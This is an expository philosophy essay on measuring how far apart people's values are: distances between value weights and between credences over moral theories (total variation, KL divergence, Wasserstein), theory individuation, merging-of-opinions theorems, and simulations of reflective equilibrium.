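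In their model, a grounding gives two numbers from −1 to 1 for each action and value, one for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and one for how praiseworthy it is not to. Cultures can ground the same value differently. Wearing black to a funeral shows respect in Western cultures, while some Asian cultures favour white. Preferences between values are numbers from 0 to 1 for each pair of values, with 0.5 for indifference. The distance between two groundings and the distance between two sets of preferences are calculated in the same way, by raising each difference to a power p, adding up the results and taking the p-th root. If p is 1, every difference counts in proportion to its size. As p grows, the largest differences dominate, and in the limit only the largest one matters.

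They illustrate the method with survey data on religiosity and permissiveness from 34 European countries, and stress that the example is simplified. Denmark and Estonia have almost the same preference for religiosity over permissiveness (0.24 and 0.26), but they judge adoption by homosexual couples differently. Denmark's judgements are 0.25 under religiosity and 0.46 under permissiveness, while Estonia's are −0.52 and −0.23. If we weight these judgements by the preferences and add them, Denmark approves (0.41) and Estonia disapproves (−0.31). Comparing only the preferences between values would miss this difference, and so would ranking the two actions in the data, because both countries rate divorce above adoption.

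The choice of p can change which value ranks first. When larger countries have more influence, the consensus preference for religiosity is 0.444 with p = 1 and 0.580 as p approaches infinity. The second number is halfway between the figures for the two most extreme countries, Georgia at 0.94 and the Czech Republic at 0.22.

Lera-Leri and colleagues argue for combining groundings and preferences in separate steps because the same p can affect them differently. With p = 2.5, for example, the combined groundings favour the most distant countries, while the combined preferences lean slightly towards the majority. A drawback of separating the steps is that, when all countries have equal influence, Georgia's understanding of permissiveness counts as much as Denmark's, even though Georgia gives permissiveness a preference of only 0.06 and Denmark gives it 0.76.

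### Differences or ratios

If two people share a grounding, we can compare their weights directly, but we still have to choose between differences and ratios. Suppose someone's weight on animals rises from 0.01 to 0.02, with the rest on people. By the ordinary distance, this change is as large as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51. But the first change doubles the weight, while the second increases it by 2%. If we compare logarithms, so that equal ratios count as equal steps, the first change is 35 times as large as the second (0.693 against 0.0198).

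Because the weights sum to 1, raising the weight on animals lowers the weight on people. In the 1980s, the statistician John Aitchison developed a distance for data that sum to a fixed total, based on the ratios between the parts. The ratio of animals to people rises from 1/99 to 2/98 when the weight on animals goes from 1% to 2%, and from 1 to 51/49 when it goes from 50% to 51%. By this distance, the first change is about 18 times as large as the second.

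Ratios describe the trade-offs a person would accept. If animals get a weight of 0.01 and people get the rest, a gain of 99 points for animals offsets a loss of one point for people. At a weight of 0.02, a gain of 49 points is enough. Ratios are also unaffected by the choice of units. Suppose two drivers give efficiency weights of 0.9 and 0.8 and the rest to sustainability, so they are 0.1 apart on the ordinary distance. If we halve the sustainability scores, we must double the sustainability weights to keep the drivers' preferences the same. After rescaling to sum to 1, their efficiency weights are 0.82 and 0.67, so the ordinary distance has grown to 0.15 while the ratio-based distance is unchanged.

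Small weights have little effect on most decisions. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, changing one weight by 0.01 changes an option's total by at most 0.01, whether the weight started at 0.01 or 0.50. So if someone chooses the best option under the new weights, its total under the old weights is at most 0.02 below the highest available.

Ratios also become infinite when a weight reaches zero, which makes them very sensitive to errors. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated a firefighter who cared only about professional standards and gave no weight to saving lives at all costs. Their method inferred a weight of 0.002 for the second value, and the inferred weights matched the firefighter's preferences in 99.4% of comparisons. But the ratio-based distance between the inferred and true weights is infinite.

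The choice of distance can also determine whether someone's values settle. The man whose concern for family honour halves every year settles towards zero on the ordinary distance, but on the ratio-based distance he moves by about the same amount every year and never settles. The ratio-based distance may give the right description if the difference between little concern and none is morally important, as it arguably is with concern for animals. For weights inferred from behaviour, though, the ordinary distance seems safer, because a very small weight is hard to tell from zero.

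### Level, spread and shape

Psychologists faced a related problem when comparing people's scores on a list of traits. Suppose Kira, Leo and Mona rate the importance of four values from 1 to 7.

| | Honesty | Loyalty | Liberty | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kira | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Leo | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Mona | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Leo is a straight-line distance of 6 from Kira, and Mona is only 2.8 from her. But Leo ranks the values exactly as Kira does, while Mona reverses Kira's order of honesty and liberty.

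Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser pointed out in 1953 that such a distance mixes three things: the level of the ratings (their mean), their spread around the mean, and their shape, or pattern of highs and lows. For k ratings with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation r, the squared distance is

k × [(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r)].

Kira and Leo differ only in level, which may just mean that Kira is more generous with high ratings. Kira and Mona differ only in shape.

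Dividing each person's ratings by their sum gives weights that add up to 1, which removes differences in overall level. Kira is then 0.06 from Leo and 0.12 from Mona, which seems the right order. But the division also creates a difference in spread. Leo's weights run from 0.17 to 0.33 and Kira's from 0.21 to 0.29, so Leo seems to have stronger priorities only because his ratings were lower.

Comparing shape alone would avoid this, but it would also ignore differences in spread, which can be real. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have the same shape as weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. But someone with the first set would give up one point on the first value for a gain of 1.4 points on the second, while someone with the other set would demand more than eight.

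Studies of language models face the same difficulty. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated attitudes to 56 values with the actions they chose in 132 scenarios, taking the absolute difference for each value. The models stated their attitudes on a graded scale but chose between only two actions. A model that mildly agrees with a value and always acts on it could therefore show a gap that comes entirely from the difference in spread between the two sets of answers.

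*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar distance over ten values, each recorded as −1, 0 or 1, and treats any absent value as neutral. If a model endorses two values and then acts against both, with the other eight absent, the distance is only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Principles as regions of cases

Describing values by weights implies that people balance several values in every decision. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a different model, in which each moral principle applies to a region in a space of cases. Cases that people consider morally similar lie close together, and each principle has one or more paradigm cases, which are its clearest examples. A new case falls under the principle whose paradigm case is nearest.

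Suppose cases differ only in how uncertain the possible harm is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nadia's paradigm case for weighing costs against benefits is at 0.2, and her paradigm case for precaution is at 0.8. Her boundary between the two principles is halfway between these cases, at 0.5. Omar's paradigm cases are at 0.2 and 0.6, so his boundary is at 0.4. They apply different principles only to cases between 0.4 and 0.5.

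This suggests measuring the distance between two people by the share of cases they assign to different principles. If cases are spread evenly along the scale, Nadia and Omar are 0.1 apart. The triangle inequality holds because, if two people assign a case differently, any third person must differ from at least one of them about it. But the distance is only a pseudometric, because people with different paradigm cases can be at distance zero. For example, someone with paradigm cases at 0.1 and 0.9 has the same boundary as Nadia. The distance also depends on how common each kind of case is.

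Critics have objected that people may not share a space at all, since one person might judge similarity by the risk of catastrophe and another by fairness. When engineering students compared ten cases about technology, their average judgements formed a stable pattern, with cases meant to illustrate the same principle close together. Individual students varied much more, and only 9% assigned all ten cases to the principles the researchers had in mind. The proposed distance works even if two people arrange the cases differently, because it uses only the principles they assign to the cases.

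However, two people who apply the same principle to a case may still disagree about what to do. Ines and Jack would both say that fairness governs the bonus, so this distance would be zero for that case, as the distance between their weights was.

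## How far apart are two sets of credences over moral theories?

Weights describe someone who has decided what matters. Alice, who was unsure whether she had to donate her £20, has not decided, so her value state is a set of credences in moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues use exact credences for convenience and believe imprecise ones would serve their purpose just as well. But the distances below need exact credences, which few people could give for their own moral beliefs.

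Suppose Petra and Quinn start with the same credences in three theories. Hedonistic utilitarianism requires the act that produces the most pleasure minus pain. Preference utilitarianism requires the act that best satisfies people's preferences. Kantianism forbids acts whose maxim could not be a universal law, even if their results would be good.

| | Hedonistic utilitarianism | Preference utilitarianism | Kantianism |
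|---|---|---|---|
| Both before | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Petra after | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Quinn after | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Petra and Quinn each moved 0.6 of credence out of hedonistic utilitarianism. Petra swapped one kind of utilitarianism for another, while Quinn mostly gave up utilitarianism, so most people would say that Quinn's views changed more.

### Total variation

Total variation is the smallest amount of credence that must move to turn one set of credences into the other. To compute it, we add up the absolute differences and halve the sum, because every bit of credence that leaves one theory arrives at another:

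TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For Petra this is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.6, and for Quinn it is also 0.6. Total variation is a metric that ranges from 0, when two people have identical credences, to 1, when there is no theory to which both give any credence.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, describes total variation as one of the strongest standard notions of distance between probability distributions. If two people are close by this measure, they give similar probabilities to every claim that the theories could settle. Total variation also limits the practical effect of a change of mind. If every theory scores every option between 0 and 1 on a common scale, moving 0.6 of credence changes an option's average score by at most 0.6. But this limit is the same for Petra and Quinn, because total variation ignores the theories' content.

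### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares ratios of credences instead of differences:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

To calculate D(p‖q), we take the logarithm of the ratio of each theory's credence in p to its credence in q, then average these logarithms, weighted by the credences in p. If a quiz gave ln(x) points for reporting a credence of x in the true theory, D(p‖q) would be the number of points that someone with credences p would expect to lose by reporting q instead, so it is a kind of regret.

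The divergence is not a metric, because it fails two of the conditions. It isn't symmetric. For Petra it is 0.91 if p is her new credences and q her old ones, but 1.08 if they are swapped. It also breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose there are only two theories, and three people give the first theory credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence from 0.5 to 0.1 is 0.51, but the two steps through 0.3 add up to 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24.

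Like the ratio-based distance between weights, the divergence can be infinite. If someone raises her credence in Kantianism from 0 to 0.01, the divergence from her new credences to her old ones is infinite, although the total variation is only 0.01. Bayes's rule doesn't allow a credence to rise from 0, but people often make this change when they first hear of a theory.

For Quinn the divergence is 1.17 in both directions, so his change does count as larger than Petra's. This is because his credence rose sevenfold, from 0.1 to 0.7, while Petra's rose fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8. It has nothing to do with Kantianism. If they had both started with 0.1 in preference utilitarianism and 0.2 in Kantianism, the same moves would have given Petra 1.17 and Quinn 0.91.

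### Wasserstein distance

To register that the two forms of utilitarianism are alike, a measure needs a ground distance, which is a prior distance between the theories themselves. The Wasserstein distance treats credence as earth to be carted from one place to another. The cost of a load is its size multiplied by the ground distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

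W(p, q) = min Σ mᵢⱼ × d(i, j)

Here mᵢⱼ is the credence moved from theory i to theory j, d(i, j) is the ground distance between them, and the minimum runs over every plan that turns p into q. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is at a ground distance of 0.1 from preference utilitarianism and 0.9 from Kantianism. Petra's move then covers a distance of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and Quinn's covers 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

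If the ground distance is a metric, so is the Wasserstein distance. The triangle inequality holds because we can combine a plan for moving credence from p to q with one from q to r, and moving credence directly to its final theory is never farther than moving it through an intermediate one. If every two different theories are exactly 1 apart, the optimal plan moves as little credence as possible, and the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. Total variation therefore treats preference utilitarianism and Kantianism as equally different from hedonistic utilitarianism.

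On a fixed, finite list of distinct theories, the Wasserstein distance is at least the total variation distance times the smallest ground distance between two theories, and at most the total variation distance times the largest. The two distances are therefore bilipschitz equivalent. But with infinitely many theories, a trajectory can have a limit under one distance and not the other.

### Where does the ground distance come from?

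The ground distance between two theories could be the largest difference between the scores they give to the same option. The Wasserstein distance then limits how much a change in credence can alter any option's average score. If the two utilitarian theories never differ by more than 0.1, Petra's averages have changed by at most 0.06, whereas total variation could only guarantee a limit of 0.6. But this ground distance requires a common scale for all the theories, which is the problem that variance normalisation was meant to solve, and a single bizarre option could determine the whole distance.

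Comparing verdicts avoids the need for a common scale. In *Social choice using moral metrics*, Halpern (2021) sets out to build a geometry of moral systems that can represent richer views than the rankings most voting methods use. He treats a moral system as a black box that receives a situation and returns a response, or a probability for each possible response. To define the distance between two systems, he assigns a probability to each situation and a distance to each pair of responses. In the simplest case, where the only responses are "permitted" and "forbidden", the distance is the chance that the two systems respond differently to a situation drawn at random.

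The table shows how three situations might produce the ground distances used above. The last two columns give weights for the situations, one set typical of a philosophy seminar and the other of a hospital ward.

| | Hedonistic | Preference | Kantian | Seminar | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a harmless promise | permitted | permitted | permitted | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Killing one person to save five | permitted | permitted | forbidden | 0.80 | 0.01 |
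| A comforting lie to a dying patient who wants the truth | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With the seminar's weights, hedonistic utilitarianism is 0.1 from preference utilitarianism and 0.9 from Kantianism, and preference utilitarianism is 0.8 from Kantianism. With the ward's weights, these distances are 0.30, 0.31 and 0.01. Preference utilitarianism is almost indistinguishable from Kantianism here because doctors and nurses often have to decide what to tell a patient but almost never have to decide whether to kill one person to save five.

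| Wasserstein distance | Seminar | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Petra's move | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Quinn's move | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Petra and Quinn after | 0.48 | 0.006 |

Petra and Quinn started with identical credences, so reflection has driven them apart under both sets of weights. The gap is wide under the seminar's weights and negligible under the ward's. There is no obvious way to choose between the two sets. Weighting situations by how often they arise seems natural for colleagues who have to work together, but it gives almost no weight to rare catastrophes, where moral theories differ most and the differences might matter most. Weighting situations by importance requires a view about what is important, and the theories disagree about that too.

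Whoever builds the measure must also choose the distances between responses, since "forbidden" might be closer to "regrettable but allowed" than to "required". They must also specify each theory's verdicts, and even Kantians disagree with each other about lying. As with the theories Parfit compared, a distance based on verdicts leaves out the theories' explanations for them.

Although this ground distance is computed from verdicts, comparing only how likely each person thinks each act is to be permitted would lose information about which verdicts go together. Suppose killing one to save five and the comforting lie are the only situations, equally weighted. Rita divides her credence equally between hedonistic utilitarianism, which permits both acts, and Kantianism, which forbids both. Sam divides his equally between preference utilitarianism, which permits only the killing, and a fourth theory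 that permits only the lie. Both think each act has a 50% chance of being permitted, so comparing those chances gives a distance of zero. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.5, which seems more accurate. If both became convinced that the killing is forbidden, Rita would conclude that the lie is forbidden too, but Sam would conclude that it is permitted.

### When do two theories count as one?

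All of these distances depend on which views we count as separate theories. If we count hedonistic and preference utilitarianism as versions of one theory, Petra's credence in utilitarianism was 0.9 before reflection and is still 0.9. Her divergence is then 0, and her total variation drops from 0.6 to 0, while Quinn's total variation stays at 0.6.

Philosophers call this the problem of theory individuation, and they have discussed it mainly as an objection to My Favourite Theory, the rule that morally uncertain people should follow the theory in which they have most credence. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who could kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. Under the rule, she should kill. She then learns that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories, each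 with a credence of 0.3. Both still require the killing, but the theory in which she has most credence is now the one that forbids it, so under the rule she should refrain, even though the only change is in how she sorts her theories.

In 2014 Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman answered that two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. The two utilitarian theories then count as one unless she thinks the subtle difference between them might someday change what she should do.

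MacAskill and colleagues reply that, on this principle, anyone will have only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. Their example is Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she spreads a credence of 0.98 equally over 98 versions that differ in a few rare cases, and gives the other 0.02 to utilitarianism. According to all 98 versions, she should prefer a slightly smaller but more equal benefit. But under My Favourite Theory she should follow utilitarianism, because her credence in it is 0.02 and her credence in each version of prioritarianism is only 0.01.

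Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks this example fails. One reason for finding the verdict on Tracy absurd is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but following that rule can lead someone through a cycle of choices that leaves her worse off. The other reason is that the 98 versions belong together. If so, he argues, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and a defender of My Favourite Theory could adopt it.

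I would resist the last step of that argument if "belong together" has to mean "are the same theory".

Distinct theories can be close to each other to varying degrees. Tracy's versions may be so similar that ignoring their combined weight would be absurd, even if no sharp line separates one theory from the next.

Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory anyway, for a different reason. Suppose someone is evenly split between two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She will then choose between an act worth 5 on her new favourite and 1 on its rival, and an act worth 4 on both. If she follows My Favourite Theory, she will choose the first act whichever theory the paper supports. But the paper has a 60% chance of supporting the true theory, so on either theory this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while planning to choose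 the second act is worth 4.

The individuation problem remains even without the rule, because distances also depend on how theories are individuated. Merging two theories can never raise total variation, since differences in opposite directions cancel and differences in the same direction add up as before, so splitting a theory can never lower it. A large total variation on a short list of theories will therefore stay large if the theories are split further, but a small one may grow. For example, two people who are each 98% confident in slightly different versions of prioritarianism could be at distance 0 on a list that treats it as one theory and 0.98 on a list that separates the versions.

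How we count theories can change whether two people's credences appear to have moved closer together. Suppose one person stays certain of hedonistic utilitarianism while another moves from certainty in Kantianism to certainty in preference utilitarianism. The total variation distance between their credences falls from 1 to 0 if the two forms of utilitarianism count as one theory, but stays at 1 if they count as two. With the seminar's ground distances, the Wasserstein distance falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which seems the most sensible description.

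The Wasserstein distance also changes little when a theory is split into similar versions. If all the versions of prioritarianism lie within 0.01 of one another, treating them as one theory changes the distance between two people by at most 0.01. This requires a ground distance, which is a distance between the theories themselves. Gustafsson and Torpman's principle is a special case of Halpern's method in which we weight each situation by the chance that a person will face it, so that two theories that always agree in the situations she could face are at distance zero. A nurse and a head of state face different situations, so they would have different lists of theories. Comparing their credences would require a set of weights that suits both.

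### Credences without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) proposes to do without the list of moral theories. Aboodi explains in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022) that Carr defends choosing the option with the highest expected value, but spreads the agent's credence over normative hypotheses of a particular type that don't amount to theories. The aim is to avoid converting one theory's units of value into another's.

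Aboodi gives the example of being unsure whether the suffering of fish is as intrinsically bad as human suffering. If hypotheses about this question were numbers, the difference between two numbers could serve as the ground distance. Someone certain that a fish's suffering matters 0.10 times as much as a human's would be 0.02 from someone certain that the figure is 0.12. Total variation would put them at the maximum distance of 1, as it does for any two people who are certain of different figures.

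We would still have to choose between differences and ratios, however. People also disagree about more than fish, so we would need to weigh the question about fish against those about promises, punishment and future generations. Aboodi shows a way to put Carr's method into practice, but he objects to her proposal on similar grounds. He argues that comparisons of value are hard to justify even when we aren't comparing theories, so removing the theories doesn't remove the difficulty. The same is true of distances. Under her proposal we no longer have to count theories, but we still have to say how far apart two answers are.

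### Does shared evidence bring credences together?

Credences, unlike most other value states, have a convergence theorem. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who start with different probabilities, see the same endless stream of evidence and update by Bayes's rule will come to agree about the future, provided that neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other considers possible. This main condition is called absolute continuity. In QuantEcon's statement of the theorem, the total variation between their forecasts of the entire future goes to zero, with probability 1 according to both of them.

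The proof follows the ratio Zₙ, which is the probability that one person, Q, gave in advance to the first n observations, divided by the probability that the other, P, gave them. P expects no change in this ratio on average, and absolute continuity ensures that it settles at a limit Z, which Q is certain will be greater than zero. After n observations, the distance between their forecasts equals P's expectation of the size of the remaining change, |Z − Zₙ|, divided by 2Zₙ. As the ratio settles, this expected change shrinks to zero, so the distance does too.

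QuantEcon illustrates merging with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic at first expects 11% heads and an optimist 89%. After 600 flips, the total variation distance between their forecasts of all future flips has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. Their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, but such small differences add up over infinitely many flips. The distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips observed, so reducing it to 0.01 would take roughly 340,000 flips.

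The theorem doesn't strictly cover this example. It only guarantees what the two people are themselves certain will happen, and both spread their credence over every possible bias, so each gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%. This case needs a different theorem. Without absolute continuity, there may be no merging. If one person is certain that the coin lands heads half the time and another is certain of 60%, no number of flips will change either person's mind, and the distance between their forecasts stays at 1.

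*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) proves a version that covers such stubborn forecasters. Either the two forecasts converge in total variation, or at least one forecaster is discredited, which roughly means that a gambler could win an unlimited amount by betting against him. In the coin example, at least one of the two stubborn people must be wrong about the frequency, and so would be discredited.

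It is much less clear what would correspond to the coin flips in ethics. The theorem is about forecasts of observations, and people can agree on all of those while disagreeing about morality. If every observation is as likely under Kantianism as under utilitarianism, no observation changes anyone's credence in either. Two people who start with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in utilitarianism will then stay 0.8 apart, even if their forecasts merge.

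Moral intuitions might count as evidence, but only if people agree about what they are evidence for. Suppose researchers put a dilemma to thousands of people, one after another. Tess and Umar both think it equally likely that 70% or 30% will give the utilitarian answer in the long run, and both have a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism. Tess trusts intuition, so she thinks 70% would mean that utilitarianism is true. Umar thinks evolution has made intuition systematically misleading, so he thinks 70% would mean that it is false. Their forecasts of the answers are identical at every stage, which meets the theorem's condition. But after ten answers, seven of them utilitarian, Tess's credence in utilitarianism is 0.97 and Umar's is 0.03, so the total variation between their credences has risen from 0 to 0.93.

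Gustafsson's example of the newly published paper assumes that a compelling argument for a theory is more likely to turn up if the theory is true, with a probability of 0.6 in the version above. This assumption would make credences merge. Suppose two people accept this figure and start with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in a theory. If they read the same 100 independent arguments, and 60 favour the theory, both their credences end up above 0.99, and the distance between them falls from 0.8 to about 0.003.

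Real arguments are seldom independent, because philosophers refine and answer one another's. Petra and Quinn may also read different arguments, since people who find utilitarianism attractive tend to read utilitarians. Philosophers also disagree about whether good arguments are more likely to favour true moral theories. Someone who thinks clever people can construct a compelling argument for almost anything would put the probability that they do at 0.5, and even a million shared arguments wouldn't change her credences.

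## What do simulations of moral reflection find under different measures?

Theorems about merging are possible because Bayes's rule specifies how to revise credences. No agreed rule exists for revising a set of accepted moral sentences, so philosophers have had to write their own rules and run them on a computer to find out where reflective equilibrium leads from different starting points.

### A model of reflective equilibrium

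The most widely used simulation rules come from *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021). The model has a fixed list of sentences, connected by a fixed set of valid arguments. A value state consists of a person's commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles taken from the same list. The theory must be fully consistent, but the commitments may conflict as long as they don't include both a sentence and its negation.

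Three scores rate each state. Let n be the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.

- Fit is 1 − (m/n)², where m measures the mismatch between commitments and theory. A commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply adds 1 to m. A consequence of the theory on which the person has no view adds 0.3.
- Systematicity is 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
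- Faithfulness is 1 − (k/n)², where k is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The total score is a weighted average of the three scores. The person alternates between two steps: picking the theory that gives the highest total with her current commitments, and picking the commitments that give the highest total with her current theory. If several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. She stops when neither step changes anything.

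Everyone in this model eventually settles, because every change raises the total, so no one can return to an earlier state, and the number of states is finite. The only open question is whether narrowing occurs.

An endpoint is a full equilibrium if no other state has a higher total and the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

### The trolley example, step by step

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with a fuller version of the earlier trolley example, in four sentences:

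- Judge: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- Switch: a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- Bridge: a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five.
- Principle: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Principle implies Judge and Bridge, and it also implies that Switch is false. Suppose Vera accepts Judge, Switch and Bridge and has no view on Principle. Her weights are 0.55 for fit, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. These are the main candidates for her first theory:

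| Theory | Fit | Systematicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Judge, Switch, Bridge | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| Judge, Switch | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Judge | 0.75 | 1 | 0.863 |

Principle contradicts one commitment (1 point) and adds a sentence Vera has no view on (0.3), so its fit is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894. A list of her three judgements fits better, but Principle scores higher overall because it covers everything with a single sentence.

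Vera then revises her commitments to suit this theory. If she adds Principle, the total is 0.966 if she keeps Switch, 0.991 if she suspends judgement on it, and 0.994 if she rejects it. She therefore rejects Switch. Another round changes nothing, so she ends in a full equilibrium, accepting Judge, Bridge and Principle and believing that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

The outcome depends heavily on the weights. Walter starts with the same three judgements but uses weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, another setting that Freivogel tests. For him, the list of three judgements scores 0.972 as a theory and Principle only 0.951. He keeps all three judgements and rejects Principle because it contradicts Switch. His final position is also a full equilibrium.

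### How far apart are two sets of accepted sentences?

Freivogel uses a weighted Hamming distance, which compares two people sentence by sentence. A sentence adds 2 points if one person accepts it and the other rejects it, 1 point if only one of them has a view, and nothing otherwise. Dividing the total by twice the number of sentences gives a distance from 0 to 1, and similarity is 1 minus this distance. Vera and Walter started at distance 0. They now contradict each other about Switch and Principle, which adds 4 points, so their distance is 4/8 = 0.5.

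Suspending judgement is halfway between accepting and rejecting, just as a tie is halfway between two orders in the Kemeny distance. We can write 1 for accepting a sentence, 0 for suspending judgement and −1 for rejecting it. The points for each sentence are then the absolute difference between two people's numbers, so the distance is a metric, like the distance along city streets. It depends on which sentences are on the list.

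Freivogel also asks whether two people's commitments are compatible, meaning that someone could accept them all without contradiction. Pairs of people at the same distance can differ in compatibility. Someone who accepts only Judge is 0.25 from someone who accepts only Bridge, and their views are compatible. Someone who accepts only Switch is also 0.25 from someone who accepts only Principle, but their views are incompatible, so one of them must be wrong.

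We also can't turn compatibility into a distance by assigning 0 to compatible pairs of people and 1 to all other pairs. A person with no views is compatible with everybody, including people who contradict each other, so the triangle inequality fails as it did when we ignored ties. A person whose own commitments clash isn't compatible with herself, so her distance from herself would be 1 instead of 0.

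A change can also show up on one measure but not the other. Suppose Xenia has Vera's weights but starts with only Judge and Switch. Her best theory is Judge alone, with a total of 0.966, so she drops Switch and ends with one principle and one commitment. The distance between her and Vera triples, from 0.125 to 0.375, but their views remain compatible.

Xenia ends at a full equilibrium, but it hardly looks like the result of moral reflection. A theory with a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity even if nothing else follows from it, so people can score higher in the model by giving up their views. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) examines such trivial endpoints and discusses other ways to measure systematicity.

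### One model, several verdicts

Freivogel's main simulations used 13,000 random argument structures. Each has seven sentences without any content and five to eight random arguments that connect them. For each structure, he generated two starting sets of at least three commitments and ran the process from both. A smaller experiment used 30 structures and started from all 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 possible sets of commitments. Both experiments used Vera's weights.

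He counts only full equilibria because, in his view, critics of reflective equilibrium need to show that people can diverge even when they apply the method perfectly. The first three rows of the table come from the pairs and the last two from the 30 structures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same commitments | – | 648 of 2,444 |
| Pairs with compatible commitments | 7% | 31% |
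| Average similarity of a pair | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Different sets of commitments (median) | 870 | 22 |
| Sentences that some accept and others reject | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Each experiment on its own provides evidence both for and against convergence. Hundreds of starting points led to only 22 endpoints, and the share of compatible pairs more than quadrupled. However, almost three quarters of the pairs did not reach the same view, and both answers to every question remained.

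The comparison of endpoints in the first row leaves out anyone whose endpoint depended on chance. Of the 26,000 starting sets, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those led to exactly one. The others led to more than one, because random choices between tied options could take the same person to different endpoints. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with seven sentences in which five starting judgements fit two rival principles equally well. The person's two possible endpoints contradict each other on four sentences, and the distance between them is 10/14, or 0.71, which is greater than the distance between Vera and Walter.

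The rise in compatibility partly reflects people sorting out their own views. Random commitments often clash, and a person with clashing commitments counts as incompatible with everyone. A full equilibrium is always consistent, so reaching one removes this obstacle even if the person moves no closer to anybody else. The published figures don't separate this effect from people moving closer together. Also, 17% of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible. According to Freivogel, this happens when only an unsystematic theory could cover both people's commitments, and each person adopts a more systematic theory that rules out the other's.

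Average similarity rose only slightly, but it rose at most levels of starting similarity, so the rise isn't just due to unusually distant pairs drifting back towards the average. After reflection, the pairs were still only about as similar as two people answering at random. Two such people would have an average similarity of 0.5 if they tossed a coin to accept or reject each sentence, and 0.56 if they chose at random between accepting, rejecting and having no view.

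Some of the fall from 870 to 22 follows from the definition of a full equilibrium, an endpoint whose commitments must be consistent and include everything they imply. In the trolley example, only 35 of the 80 possible starting sets meet this condition, so the other 45 couldn't be endpoints under any weights. The count also doesn't measure how far apart the endpoints are.

The last row is the most demanding test, because one dissenting endpoint out of 22 is enough to keep a sentence in dispute. Freivogel doesn't think this result threatens reflective equilibrium, since it takes very different starting points to produce it. Only 8 of 30,879 individual starting sets led by chance to endpoints that together included both answers to every question. He concludes that the method promotes agreement to some extent.

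### Does the preference for simple theories bring people together?

Freivogel suggests that systematicity explains the gain in agreement, because it limits the theories worth considering. He repeated the experiments with four other sets of weights.

| Fit, systematicity, faithfulness | Same endpoint | Compatible, before and after | Similarity, before and after | Endpoints (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
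| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 | 55 |

The number of endpoints rises steadily as systematicity gets less weight, which supports his explanation. The evidence from pairs is weaker. The setting with the least systematicity also has the most faithfulness, which ties people to their different starting points. In the first three rows, faithfulness stays at 0.10. When systematicity falls from 0.35 to 0.20, the share of compatible pairs stays the same and the share with the same endpoint rises slightly.

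Even in these extra runs, both people in a pair always had the same weights. The simulations therefore couldn't show people diverging as Vera and Walter did, who had the same judgements and heard the same arguments but gave different weight to simplicity and to loyalty to their starting views. Real people presumably differ in this way, so the simulations may overstate how often two people would agree.

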